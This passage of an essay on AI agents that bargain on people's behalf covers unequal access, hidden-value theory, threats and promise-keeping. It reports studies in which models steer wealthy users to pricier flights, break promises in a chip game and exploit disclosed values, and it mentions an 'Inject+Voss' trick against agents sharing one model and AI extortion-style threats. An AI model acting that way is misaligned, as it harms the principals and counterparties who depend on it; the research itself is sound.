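A single model may also treat its users differently. Researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University had 13 models shop for fictional people, and eight of them recommended more expensive products to the richer ones, as The News International reported in *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds*. The flights that Claude Opus 4.8 recommended cost an average of $198 more for wealthy profiles than for poor ones. Some wealthy people may prefer a better flight, but even when users explicitly asked for the cheapest one, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended tickets averaging $336 to the rich and $128 to the poor, according to Rzeczpospolita's *„I ty, Brutusie?”*. The study has not yet been peer-reviewed, and it tested shopping advice, not bargaining. The bias here hurt the rich, but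 a model that guesses what its principal can afford could also settle for too little on behalf of someone it assumes is poor.

Equal access to one model would therefore remove one cause of unequal results. People would still differ in their instructions, their time, how the model treats them, their wealth and their options if bargaining fails.

### Cheaper models, vouchers and public defenders

Good models soon become cheap, so one could argue that any gap will be temporary. This argument is convincing about mistakes, because once a cheap model reliably refuses contracts that lose money, its user is safe from them whatever model the other side has. It is less convincing about the division of the surplus, which depends on how the two representatives compare. If the poor get last year's best model and the rich get this year's, both groups' representatives improve, but the gap between them may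 remain.

Firms also have more reason than households to pay for a better representative, because they make more deals. If a better representative gains its principal $2.50 per deal, a household that makes 200 deals a year would pay up to $500 a year for it. A retail chain that makes ten million deals a year would pay up to $25 million, which is enough to hire specialists to test prompts full-time or to train its own model.

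Specialised training can make a large difference. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained to bargain as a buyer. Against a simulated seller who refused to yield, it closed 40% of deals, compared with less than 7% for GPT-5.4. The test was narrow, since it used only one kind of seller. But a model of that size is fairly cheap to run, so if the result holds more widely, the main obstacle for households would be the cost of training, which a public body or a charity could cover once for everybody.

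Vouchers, which Krier suggests, would most help people who would otherwise face a company's AI with no representative. They would do less to get people a good one. If users can't tell Opus from Haiku by their deals, providers will compete for their vouchers with advertising and free extras. Whoever runs the scheme could publish test results, such as the price each model got for the same bike from the same buyer. Given what Liang and Xu found, the tests would need to score buying and selling separately, against models from several companies.

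Rich people could also add their own money to the voucher and buy a better representative. A ban on this would be hard to enforce, since they could still hire an expert to write the prompt. A voucher can therefore guarantee everyone a minimum standard of representation, but not equal representation.

A public-defender system would go further. A public office would choose the AI model, interview the client and write the instructions, so clients wouldn't need to be skilled at instructing an AI. The office would also see thousands of deals. If a bike like yours sold for $65 last week, it would know that and advise you to refuse $38. No individual user has that information, but a large company on the other side might.

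The office would have its own weaknesses. It could easily save money by using a cheaper model or shortening interviews, because clients who can't see the quality of their representation wouldn't complain. It would often represent both landlord and tenant, or have to bargain against the government that funds it. And if all its representatives ran on one model, a trick that worked against one would work against all of them. Inject+Voss succeeded against opponents that all used the same model.

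Human public defenders handle a limited number of serious cases, and AI public defenders should probably do the same. People don't need one for a small purchase such as a lamp. But a bad lease, employment contract or debt settlement can hurt a person for years, so it would be worth paying for a long interview, a well-tested model and someone to check the result.

When a dispute affects many people in the same way, sharing a representative may work better than public provision. If the 10,000 residents in Krier's factory example each paid $5, they could spend $50,000 on one representative, which could buy preparation that usually only companies can afford. But a factory's only neighbour would have nobody to share the cost with.

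## Why hidden information blocks deals that would help both sides

Two AI representatives can be loyal, equally capable and well informed about their own principals, and still miss a deal that would have helped both sides. This can happen because neither knows what the deal is worth to the other.

Suppose the woman above the bar has a right to quiet, and the bar wants to pay her for one night of late music. The music is worth more to the bar if it has a party booked, and the noise bothers her more if she has to get up early. Each side can put a dollar figure on its own stake, but knows only that the other's is between $0 and $100. Tonight the music is worth $60 to the bar, and she would need $40 to make up for the lost sleep, so any price in between would leave both better off. But if the bar's representative admits to $60, hers can ask for $59, and if hers admits to $40, the bar's can offer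 $41. So the bar offers less than the music is worth to it, and she asks for more than she needs. If they go too far, her asking price stays above the bar's offer and they make no deal.

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem from the representative's position. A buyer's agent has to know the most its user would pay, or it can't tell when to walk away. If the seller's agent learned that number, it could use it to decide how hard to push.

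Holding out for a better price can raise a bargainer's average gain even when it is certain to lose some deals. In an example from Manea and Maskin, a seller has something she doesn't need, and the buyer is equally likely to value it at 3 or at 7. She can always sell at 3, but asking for 7 earns her 3.5 on average because it succeeds half the time. She therefore asks for 7, and half the time a worthwhile deal fails. If the higher value were 5 instead, she would ask for 3 and always sell, and the average combined gain would rise from 3.5 to 4.

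Faster communication wouldn't help the seller, because a buyer who values the item at 7 will still claim to value it at 3.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A cleverer procedure might seem able to get the truth out of both sides. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can do so in every case without losing some deals. Their theorem covers one buyer, one seller and one indivisible thing, under these conditions:

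- Each side knows its own value but knows only how likely the other side's possible values are.
- The two values are independent, so neither is a clue to the other. Their ranges overlap, and every value within each range is possible.
- Taking part is voluntary. Once a side knows its own value, it must expect to do at least as well by bargaining as by staying out.
- No outsider puts money in.
- Both sides care only about their average gain, and a dollar is worth the same to them however many they have.

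Under these conditions, no procedure produces a deal every time the buyer values the thing more than the seller does.

"Procedure" here includes haggling, sealed bids, deadlines and a million messages a second. Myerson and Satterthwaite cover all of them at once with the revelation principle. For any bargaining game, there could be a machine that asks two self-interested people for their true values in confidence, then plays the strategies they would have settled on in that game. The results would be the same as in the original game, and neither person would gain by lying, because the machine would then play a worse strategy for them. So a proof that covers all machines that people answer honestly also covers every bargaining game. A pair of loyal AI representatives is very close to such a machine, which is why making them smarter doesn't avoid the theorem.

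The proof depends on how much money it takes to make both sides honest. The bar will state its true value if its price doesn't depend on what it says. A procedure could charge the bar exactly what the noise costs the woman, which is $40 tonight. Understating its value would then never lower the price and might lose the deal. She will be honest too if she receives exactly what the music is worth to the bar, which is $60. But then the bar pays $40 and she receives $60, so somebody has to supply the other $20. The gap arises because each side has to gain the whole $20 surplus, and the deal creates only $20 in total.

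An entry fee could cover the shortfall, but a bar with almost nothing to gain that night would refuse to pay it. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other payment scheme avoids the shortfall.

Because of the overlap condition, the theorem applies only when people can't be sure that there is a deal to be made. If everyone knows that late music is always worth more than $50 to the bar and always costs the woman less than $50, a fixed price of $50 works every night.

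### What one pair of bargainers loses

Economists usually work through this problem with values from 0 to 1, all equally likely. The case of the bar and the woman is the same problem, with 1 standing for $100.

| Procedure | When there is a deal | Share of nights | Average surplus | Share of possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both values known | Value exceeds cost | 1/2 | 1/6 ($16.67) | 100% |
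| Best possible with hidden values | Value exceeds cost by at least 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64 ($14.06) | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Value above 1/2, cost below it | 1/4 | 1/8 ($12.50) | 75% |
| Broker who maximises profit | Value exceeds cost by at least 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 ($8.33) | 50% |

The second row comes from a simple game. The bar and the woman each write down a price at the same time, and if the bar's is at least as high as hers, they trade at the midpoint. In the best equilibrium, the bar offers two-thirds of its value plus $8.33, and she asks for two-thirds of her cost plus $25. Tonight the bar offers $48.33 and she asks for $51.67. Her price is about three dollars too high, so they don't trade and lose a surplus of $20.

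The offers lead to a deal only when the bar's true value exceeds her true cost by at least $25. On a unit square with the bar's value along one side and her cost along the other, those nights fill a triangle with area ½ × (3/4)² = 9/32. The average surplus on those nights is 1/2, so the average over all nights is 1/2 × 9/32 = 9/64. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other voluntary, unsubsidised procedure has a higher average surplus.

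So 44% of the worthwhile deals fail, but they are the small ones, which would have been worth about $12 on average, compared with $50 for the deals that go ahead. They are small relative to how uncertain each side is about the other's value. If both values ranged from 0 to 10 cents, the same 16% of the surplus would disappear, even if the negotiation cost nothing to compute.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) describes this kind of hidden information as a fundamental transaction cost. On that view, hidden information doesn't refute the Coase theorem, which assumes there are no transaction costs. But then Krier can't conclude that AI makes transaction costs small just because it makes lawyers' work cheap.

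The 84% applies only to this example, and other patterns of values give other figures. *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2021) proves that even in the worst case, the best procedure secures at least a tenth of the possible surplus. McAfee's *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (2007) shows that private information need not destroy more than half of the surplus if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

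### Facts that can be verified and values that can't

Some hidden information is factual, and AI could make facts much easier to prove. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) considers an inventor who can't sell an idea without showing it, but may not get paid once the buyer has seen it. The paper's solution uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to look into. The inventor's AI agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent inside this environment. If the agents agree on a price within the buyer's budget, the system releases the invention and the payment together; otherwise, it deletes everything.

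Such hardware sometimes gets hacked, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret between machines from several providers. They calculate that this protects only secrets below a certain value. Above it, the providers would gain more by colluding to steal the secret than they would risk in penalties.

The scheme works in their model because once the buyer's agent has seen the invention, both sides know what it is worth. The bar and the woman lack that shared knowledge. The bar can use its bookings to prove that it has a party of forty tonight, and she can use her work roster to prove that she starts at six, but no document can prove how much she minds losing two hours' sleep.

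Verified facts can still make the deal possible by narrowing the ranges. If the booking shows that the bar's value is between $60 and $100, and the roster shows that her cost is between $0 and $50, a price of $55 always benefits both sides. The bar might prefer to keep its bookings private, but a bar with no party would show them to get a lower price. Her representative could therefore treat a refusal to show them as a sign that there is a party.

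Agents might also agree to disclose information under certain conditions. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by DiGiovanni and Clifton in which conditional disclosure sustains efficient outcomes. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that DiGiovanni and Clifton's approach requires agents to reveal their source code, which may be impractical. Companies that sell AI representatives would probably refuse to reveal that code.

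The woman's AI representative could show the bar its record of what she wants, but if she knows it will, she has reason to exaggerate to the representative, so the record may not be reliable evidence of how much she values her sleep. Evidence from her behaviour would be harder to fake, since few people would lose sleep for months to support a claim. But sharing that evidence would reveal a good deal of her private life to the bar, and it might still not show how much the sleep is worth to her in dollars.

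Sealed computation has the same limit. A sealed machine could take both figures, check whether a deal exists, set a price and delete the rest. This would help if talks failed, because neither side would have the other's figure to exploit next week. But this is the confidential machine from the proof, so it can't capture more than 84% of the possible gains. If it splits the difference between the figures it receives, the bar will enter $48.33 and the woman $51.67.

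A rule against lying wouldn't stop this either. An offer of $48.33 is not a false statement, because the bar's representative never claims that the bar can't go higher. If a stricter rule required representatives to state their true limits, principals would distort the limits they give their representatives.

### When agents see everything

Erdogan and colleagues tested what happens when agents can see one another's true values. They ran ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in three kinds of market and told each agent to maximise its own gains. Each market used copies of a single model, and they varied how much the agents knew about one another.

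In one market, three buyers and three sellers each named a single price at the same time. Claude Opus 5.5 agents realised 94.6% of the possible surplus when they knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, but 64.1% when they saw every exact value and cost. For Grok 4.7 agents, the share fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. The agents used the exact figures to demand better prices, so fewer buyers offered enough to meet a seller's price.

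Results were more mixed when one buyer and one seller haggled over a price. The researchers scored each negotiation from 0 for no deal to 1 for an even split. When the agents learned the exact figures instead of only whether a deal was possible, GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.71 to 0.83, while Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17. Full disclosure removes the obstacle the theorem describes, but it also lets a greedy agent see exactly how much it could take.

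This suggests that a sealed machine should release as little as possible, perhaps only that a deal exists. But Erdogan and colleagues gave the agents true information, whereas in practice the machine would have to get its figures from the principals.

### Giving up one of the conditions

Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, reads the theorem as a choice about which desirable property to give up. One option is to let an outsider pay. In the bar example, raising the average surplus by $2.60 would take a subsidy of at least $16.67 a night, as much as the whole surplus from perfect trading. The money wouldn't be wasted, since it would go to the bar and the woman, but taxpayers could reasonably ask why they should provide it.

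The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* points out that a mediator who brings no money doesn't help. One who wants a profit makes things worse. The broker in the last row of the table blocks every deal worth less than $50 and keeps half of the remaining surplus. A company that ran both representatives and took a cut of each deal could be tempted to do the same.

A mediator can do more if the two sides don't yet know their own values. *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (Schottmüller, 2023) shows that knowing less about their own values can help people trade better. Suppose the bar learns only whether the night is worth more than $33.33 to it, and the woman learns only whether the noise would cost her less than $66.67. They trade at $50 if both answers are yes. This captures 88.9% of the possible surplus, and finer categories bring it to about 97.5%. Some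 bad trades go through, but people with only a rough idea of their value have less to hide. The paper also reports a "shuttle diplomacy" procedure, devised by Gottardi and Mezzetti, that captures 100% of the surplus by having a mediator go back and forth and reveal a little more to each side at every visit.

An AI that forecasts how much the bar would earn from a late night could fill this role for the bar. It would be harder to keep the woman from knowing that she has to get up at six.

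Giving up voluntary participation on each night looks more practical. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite earlier work on procedures that are efficient and need no subsidy, but that leave some people expecting to lose once they know their own values. If the bar and the woman signed up for a year, before either knew what any night would be worth to them, both could expect to gain over the year. AI representatives would suit this well because they could run the procedure every night without bothering anybody. But someone who already knows that she sleeps lightly may refuse to sign. The arrangement also requires commitment, since it collapses if people can drop out on their bad nights.

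Splitting the right between the two sides at the start could also help. According to Schottmüller, economists have shown that the theorem fails when initial ownership is more even. If the bar and the woman each owned half of the right to decide about late nights, neither would know in advance whether they would end up buying the other's half or selling their own. Exaggerating the right's value would help a seller but hurt a buyer, so it would be risky.

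Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, find an exception to the theorem by questioning its condition about money. They show that efficient trade becomes possible if people are cautious enough, or if their wealth affects their choices enough, and they argue that realistic levels are sufficient. An earlier draft of the paper explains that the procedure relies on choosing the probability that each side gets the good. For the bar, a lottery would sometimes decide whether the music plays, which people might find odd.

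### More buyers and more sellers

Competition is the most dependable remedy. Each side's claim directly affects the price when one buyer faces one seller, but with hundreds of each, other people's bids largely set the price. A trader who misstates a value then hardly changes the price and may miss a worthwhile trade. *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* calls a single buyer facing a single seller the worst case and notes that the loss per person shrinks towards zero as the market grows.

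A larger market can lose little to hidden information under a procedure that Aldridge attributes to McAfee. Suppose three drivers value a parking space at $9, $7 and $5.50, and three residents would rent theirs out for at least $2, $4 and $5. All three pairs could gain from a deal. The operator drops the last pair and uses its figures as prices, so the other drivers pay $5.50 and the other residents receive $5. The driver who values a space at $9 can't lower her price by claiming $6, because her own bid doesn't set it. The market loses a deal worth 50 cents out of a total surplus of $10.50, and the operator keeps a dollar. With a thousand pairs, the market would still lose at most one deal, the least valuable.

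Aldridge describes laboratory experiments from 1962 in which Vernon Smith's traders came close to full efficiency almost immediately, although they didn't know one another's values. In 1993 Gode and Sunder got nearly the same result from programs that bid at random, as long as they couldn't trade at a loss. Efficiency therefore seems to depend more on a market's rules than on its traders' skill.

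This supports the part of Krier's proposal that deals with parking, lifts to work or off-peak electricity, where many people offer much the same thing. AI representatives could thicken these markets by finding trading partners that nobody would bother to look for today. Thicker markets do little for the woman, who lives above one bar and can't buy her quiet from anyone else. A group of 10,000 people who breathe the same smoke doesn't make a thick market either, because they have to accept or refuse it together, which makes hidden values a bigger problem.

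### How people and AI agents did with hidden values

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much surplus people and AI systems capture when values are hidden. They recruited 216 people in the United States for a chip-trading game much like the one in *Choose Your Agent*, also with three players and nine turns. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone. For every other colour, each player had a private value drawn at random between 10 cents and a dollar.

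The researchers then replayed the same 144 games with three kinds of AI agents. Two were language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, both May 2024 versions. The third was a Bayesian agent, a program written for this game. It estimated how likely each possible value was for the other players, made the offer with the highest expected gain, and updated its estimates after every acceptance or refusal. People and each kind of agent played only against their own kind.

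| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Humans | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |

The percentages are shares of the largest surplus that someone who knew every value could have arranged without making any player worse off. GPT-4o did about as well as people, but in a typical accepted trade with three colours it gave 1.6 chips for each one it got, while people swapped one for one. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered and were often refused, yet their groups gained the most.

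It's unclear how much of the missing 20% to 63% the theorem explains. Qian and colleagues cite it to explain why nobody should expect to reach 100%, but they didn't calculate the most that self-interested players could achieve with hidden values. The 84% from the bar example doesn't apply here, because that example involves two people and one indivisible thing. Players also ran out of turns and could swap only two colours at a time, which would have reduced their surplus even if every value had been visible.

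The Bayesian agents knew no more about the other players' values at the start than GPT-4o did, so much of GPT-4o's shortfall probably came from poor play. But the Bayesian agents accepted any offer that left them better off instead of holding out for a better one. The theorem is about traders who hold out when doing so benefits them, so a group that doesn't may exceed the theorem's limit. A representative that wanted the most for its principal might refuse some of the offers the Bayesian agents accepted.

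The 62% is also out of date as a measure of what language models can do. In a trading game run by Erdogan and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol agents realised 97.7% of the possible surplus when they knew only how the other side ranked the goods, and 90.8% when they saw exact values. That game was easier, though, with two players who each preferred the goods the other had plenty of.

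## How threats and broken promises defeat agreement

Two people have 100 to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. Both know this, so neither has anything to hide. Each sends an AI representative, which can be flexible or stubborn. Two flexible representatives split the money equally. A stubborn one demands 70 and cannot back down, and a flexible one accepts 30 if that is all it can get.

| | Second person sends a flexible one | Second person sends a stubborn one |
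|---|---|---|
| First person sends a flexible one | 50 and 50 | 30 and 70 |
| First person sends a stubborn one | 70 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

A stubborn representative brings in 70 instead of 50 against a flexible opponent, so the equal split isn't stable. But if the opponent is stubborn, it is better to be flexible and bring in 30 than to get nothing. Game theorists call this situation Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither person knows what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each sends a stubborn representative 40% of the time. Both then average 42 instead of 50, because two stubborn representatives meet in 16% of cases and the whole 100 is lost.

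In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that a bargainer can gain by giving up its freedom to concede, as long as the other side can see that it has done so. A secret order to hold out for 70 is useless, because the other side won't yield to an order it doesn't know about. A user can give an AI representative this order in one line of a prompt, but its use is limited today because the other side can't check it. Anthropic is reportedly considering signed documents that would verify a user's instructions. These could also prove that a representative has no authority to accept less than 70.

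When each side can see the other's commitments, whoever commits first gets the 70, because the other side can then get at most 30. This gives both sides a reason to hurry, and people who study conflict between AI systems worry about such commitment races. A representative in a hurry commits before it knows how much there is to divide or whether the other side has just committed too. This worry comes from theory, and it matters less where there are many possible partners, because a seller who insists on 70 will mostly lose customers. It matters more for people who are stuck with each other, like the woman and the bar downstairs.

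The choice of representatives can go wrong even when none of them is stubborn. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat this choice as a separate game that the principals play before their representatives meet. In their example, two parties preparing to negotiate a contract can each use an expensive AI model or a cheap one, and the second party can also add a tool that looks up market prices. Better models increase the surplus, but each party pays the full cost of its own model. The tool also increases the surplus, but it shifts bargaining power towards the second party.

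Whatever the other party does, each does best with the cheap model, and the second does best by adding the tool. Both end up with 3.90, but they would have had 3.91 and 4.23 if both had paid for the expensive model and left out the tool. The first party's loss is tiny, and the researchers chose the formulas that produce these numbers, so the example shows only that sensible individual choices can leave both sides worse off, not how often this happens.

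### What a threat is worth

A stubborn representative can only deny the other side a deal, while a threat makes having no deal worse. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide and fallbacks of 0, so Nash's solution gives them 50 each. Now A commits to harming B by 40 if the talks fail, which would cost A 10. The fallbacks become −10 for A and −40 for B, and Nash's solution maximises

(a + 10)(b + 40), where a + b = 100

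The two gains add up to 150, so each is 75. A gets 65 and B gets 35. The threat has moved 15 from B to A, which is half the difference between the harm to B and the harm to A. By this formula, a side gains from any threat that would hurt the other side more than itself. An AI system that can search through thousands of possible actions will probably find some threats like this.

The threat works only because A is committed to it. Once the talks had failed, A would lose 10 and gain nothing by harming B, so B could ignore the threat if A were still free to choose. If B makes the same threat in return, both fallbacks drop to −50 and the split goes back to 50–50. Neither side has gained anything, but if the talks fail, each now loses another 50 as well as the deal.

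### When a voluntary deal is extortion

B signs willingly, since 35 is much better than −40. The deal is efficient and leaves both sides better off than their fallbacks. But B would have received 50 if A had made no threat.

The same thing could happen above the bar. Suppose the bar has the right to play late music and closes on Mondays. Its representative offers the woman a quiet Monday for $30 and says the bar will otherwise play music to an empty room. The bar has no use for music on a Monday except to be paid for turning it off, but the offer looks the same as an honest offer to cancel a profitable party. If she pays, the bar also has a reason to look for other quiet nights to sell her.

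*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes threats roughly as harmful actions that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in. That covers the Monday speakers but not a factory that would run anyway. It also covers strikes, since workers lose wages by striking and would rather not do it. But most people don't call a strike extortion, because the workers are withholding labour that the employer has no right to.

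So it also matters whether A threatens to take something that belongs to B or only to withhold something of its own. A gang that charges a shopkeeper for not breaking his windows is clearly extorting him, because it has no right to break them and no other interest in doing so. The bar is a harder case because it has a right to make noise. Some legal systems restrict rights when people use them only to hurt someone, for example by banning fences built purely to annoy a neighbour. Krier's proposal would need many more rules like that, because it turns small permissions into things people can sell.

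Such rules are hard to apply when the facts are private. The bar's representative could claim that the staff have started holding a party on Mondays, and the woman's representative would have trouble disproving it.

### Refusing to pay and deflecting the harm

B could adopt a rule of never giving in to threats. Making the threat is then pointless for A, provided A knows about the rule and believes it before committing. If both have already committed, they reach no deal, and A loses 10 and B loses 40. This is the same clash between two stubborn representatives, with higher stakes. The rule also needs a good definition of a threat, since a representative that treats every hard demand as extortion will turn down deals its principal would have liked.

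Language models may not be good at telling damaging threats from pointless ones. In preliminary tests by Oesterheld and colleagues, some models seemed inclined never to give in. But even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to damaging ones. The researchers had to write more elaborate prompts before they could run their main experiment. The work used models from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may do better.

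Their own proposal is meant to limit the damage when a threat fails and is carried out, though some threats would still succeed. Suppose Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that exists only to attract threats. The agent now cares as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can threaten to burn the money instead, with the same cost to her and the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

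A surrogate goal makes bargaining safer but not fairer. In the example with A and B, the split would stay at 65–35, but if the talks collapsed, A would burn 10 and B would lose nothing instead of 40. A surrogate goal works only if Alice believes that Bob's agent cares about the burnt money. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat unless Bob also makes his agent slightly less likely to give in to the harmful one.

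Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a goal in 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. A model succeeded if it gave in to both equally often. Simply explaining the goal in a prompt worked badly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better, as did a three-step method in which the model detects a threat to burn money, rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and answers the rewritten version without seeing the original. That method also had the fewest side effects on other tasks. The experiment didn't test whether people who make threats would switch to threatening to burn money, and Bob is protected only if they do.

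### Programs that read each other

Software can let the other side inspect how it will decide, which human negotiators can't do. Suppose each person in the first example submits a program that accepts 50 if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise refuses every deal. Each person then gets 50. Anyone who switches to a stubborn program gets nothing, so neither wants to switch. This is a program equilibrium, an idea Tennenholtz introduced in 2004.

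A different pair of programs would make a 70–30 split just as stable. One program takes 70 if it detects that the other will accept 30, and refuses everything else. The second person can then do no better than submit a program that accepts 30. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains that, under results of this kind, any feasible outcome can be stable if it gives each side at least what it could guarantee for itself alone. To agree on one of these outcomes, the two sides may first have to agree on what would happen without a deal, and in Chicken each can claim that the other would have swerved.

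In practice, each side must also know that the code it was shown is the code that will run. A test for identical programs fails if one has an extra comma. Nobody can work out how a large language model will bargain by reading its code, so the binding rule would have to be in a simpler program around the model.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for "safe Pareto improvements", which are agreements that help both sides no matter which side would have backed down. In one example, two players face the original game below, in which the first number is the first player's payoff.

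| What the players choose | Original game | Replacement game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

The second player also has an option called Concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second player 0. The second player would never choose it unpaid, because swerving is always better for them. But Concede gives the highest combined payoff of any outcome, so it becomes useful once the players can pay each other.

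The two players sign a binding agreement to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper, and the agreement sets what they will do for each pair of slips. If the first player wrote "dare" and the second wrote "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays back 3, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both wrote "dare", a lottery decides between a real crash and both swerving, and each player averages −2.

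Every payoff in the replacement game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. The incentives have the same structure, so someone who would have dared in the original game should also write "dare" on the slip. Neither player does worse in any row, so both can sign even if they disagree completely about which row they will end up in. The argument assumes that people play games with the same structure in the same way.

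Payments between the two people can't do this for the division of 100. Whenever at least one representative is flexible, they already share the full 100, so only the deadlock could improve. But a less painful deadlock would make stubbornness safer, which would change the game.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by having the two people sell an outsider a ticket before choosing their representatives. The ticket pays 100 if both representatives turn out to be stubborn. The deal then goes ahead, but the outsider gets all the money, so this outcome is as bad for the two people as a deadlock. If each representative is stubborn 40% of the time, the ticket pays out in 16% of cases and is worth 16. The two people split the price, which raises their average from 42 to 50 each.

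The scheme works only if neither person can commit to anything before the sale, the buyer has no influence over the representatives, and the price stays secret until afterwards so that nobody learns from it. Somebody also has to enforce the ticket, because after a deadlock both people would prefer to tear it up and share the 100.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that "renegotiate" when their default choices would clash, switching to an outcome that is better for both.

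There may be several of these improvements, and the two sides may disagree about which to choose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each of seven sizes. Allowing payments made safe improvements much more common but tended to make agreeing on one harder, since the players could now argue over who should receive the gain.

### What a mediator can do

A mediator could toss a coin to decide who sends a stubborn representative and who sends a flexible one. Madmon and Tennenholtz use this method for two parties who prefer different formats for their agents' messages, and it also works for the division of 100. The loser of the toss knows the result and does better by yielding, while the winner has no reason to settle for half. Each person averages 50 and they avoid deadlock, though any single deal is lopsided.

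A mediator with the power to impose fines could get an equal split every time. With a fine of 21 for stubbornness, a stubborn representative would get 49 against a flexible one, less than the 50 from an equal split, so nobody would be stubborn or pay the fine. But the mediator would have to distinguish a stubborn representative from one whose principal really can't accept less than 70, and the least a principal can accept is private information.

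Madmon and Tennenholtz also consider what happens if the platform in their contract example bans the market-price tool. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, which they count as an improvement, but the first party gets all of the gain and the second drops from 3.90 to 3.85. They acknowledge that mediation can take from some to give to others, and suggest that designers could require that nobody loses.

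They then applied the idea to data on 13 language models that bargained by alternating offers. If each side picks the model that is best for itself, one picks Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other picks Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A platform that allowed only certain Gemini models would raise the two sides' combined gains by about 11%. Giving both principals vouchers if they both followed the platform's recommendation would raise those gains by about 30%, at a cost equal to a tenth of the original gains. The 11% increase depends on excluding one particular Gemini model. If that model stays on the list, the two sides may settle on a pair that does worse than with no mediator.

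A platform that restricts people to its own models may have motives other than helping them agree. The researchers accept that badly designed intervention can do more harm than good, and want tests that show when intervention is needed.

### When one side has to go first

Suppose the bar and the woman agree on a price without any threats. Late music is worth $80 to the bar, and it promises to pay her $60 the next morning. Once the music has played, the bar gains nothing by paying. If she insists on the money first, the bar has to trust her not to complain to the council anyway. Economists call this the hold-up problem. People refuse worthwhile deals because they would have to bear their costs first and then depend on the other side.

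Escrow solves the problem when a third party can check what happened. An escrow service would hold the $60 and release it once a microphone showed that the music had stopped at two. It would help much less with a promise to keep the volume "reasonable". The service must also cost less than the surplus, which may be a fraction of a cent for Krier's smallest payments.

Reputation costs less, but it works only if the parties expect future deals. The bar gains $20 each night it pays, and would save $60 by cheating once. If the woman would never deal with a bar that cheated her, and *p* is the chance after each night with a deal that there will be another, the future deals are worth 20p/(1 − p) to the bar, which exceeds $60 only if *p* is above 75%. A bar that plans to stay for years would probably pay, but a truck that drives down the street once would not, unless people on other streets heard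 about it. An AI agent's reputation may not be worth much either, since anyone can delete the agent and start another. The reputation would have to belong to the principal or the provider, who can't disappear so easily.

Courts are the last resort in Krier's scheme. They work well for leases and employment contracts between private parties, but much less well for promises by people who control the state, and nobody will hire a lawyer over $60. Unlike automatic escrow, however, courts can look at how an agreement came about and refuse to enforce it if one side signed under duress. An escrow program that checks only whether the speakers were silent would pay the bar for its Monday threat.

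### Whether AI agents keep their contracts

Two experiments from 2026 tested how language models behave when one side can break its promise. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had six models each play a game against a copy of itself. The players tried to cross a board of red and blue squares, paying for each step with a chip of the square's colour. One player started with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones. A player earned 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each leftover chip. The players could promise to pay for some of each other's later steps, but nothing forced them to keep those promises.

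Without contracts, the models failed to keep 32% of these promises on average. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for Qwen-3-30B, a small model from Alibaba. Some failures were not deliberate, because the player had run out of the right chips.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, another model turned the terms into code that transferred the chips automatically, and a player that didn't have the chips it owed scored zero. In a second version, the terms stayed in ordinary language, and the other model reread the whole negotiation at every turn to decide whether they applied.

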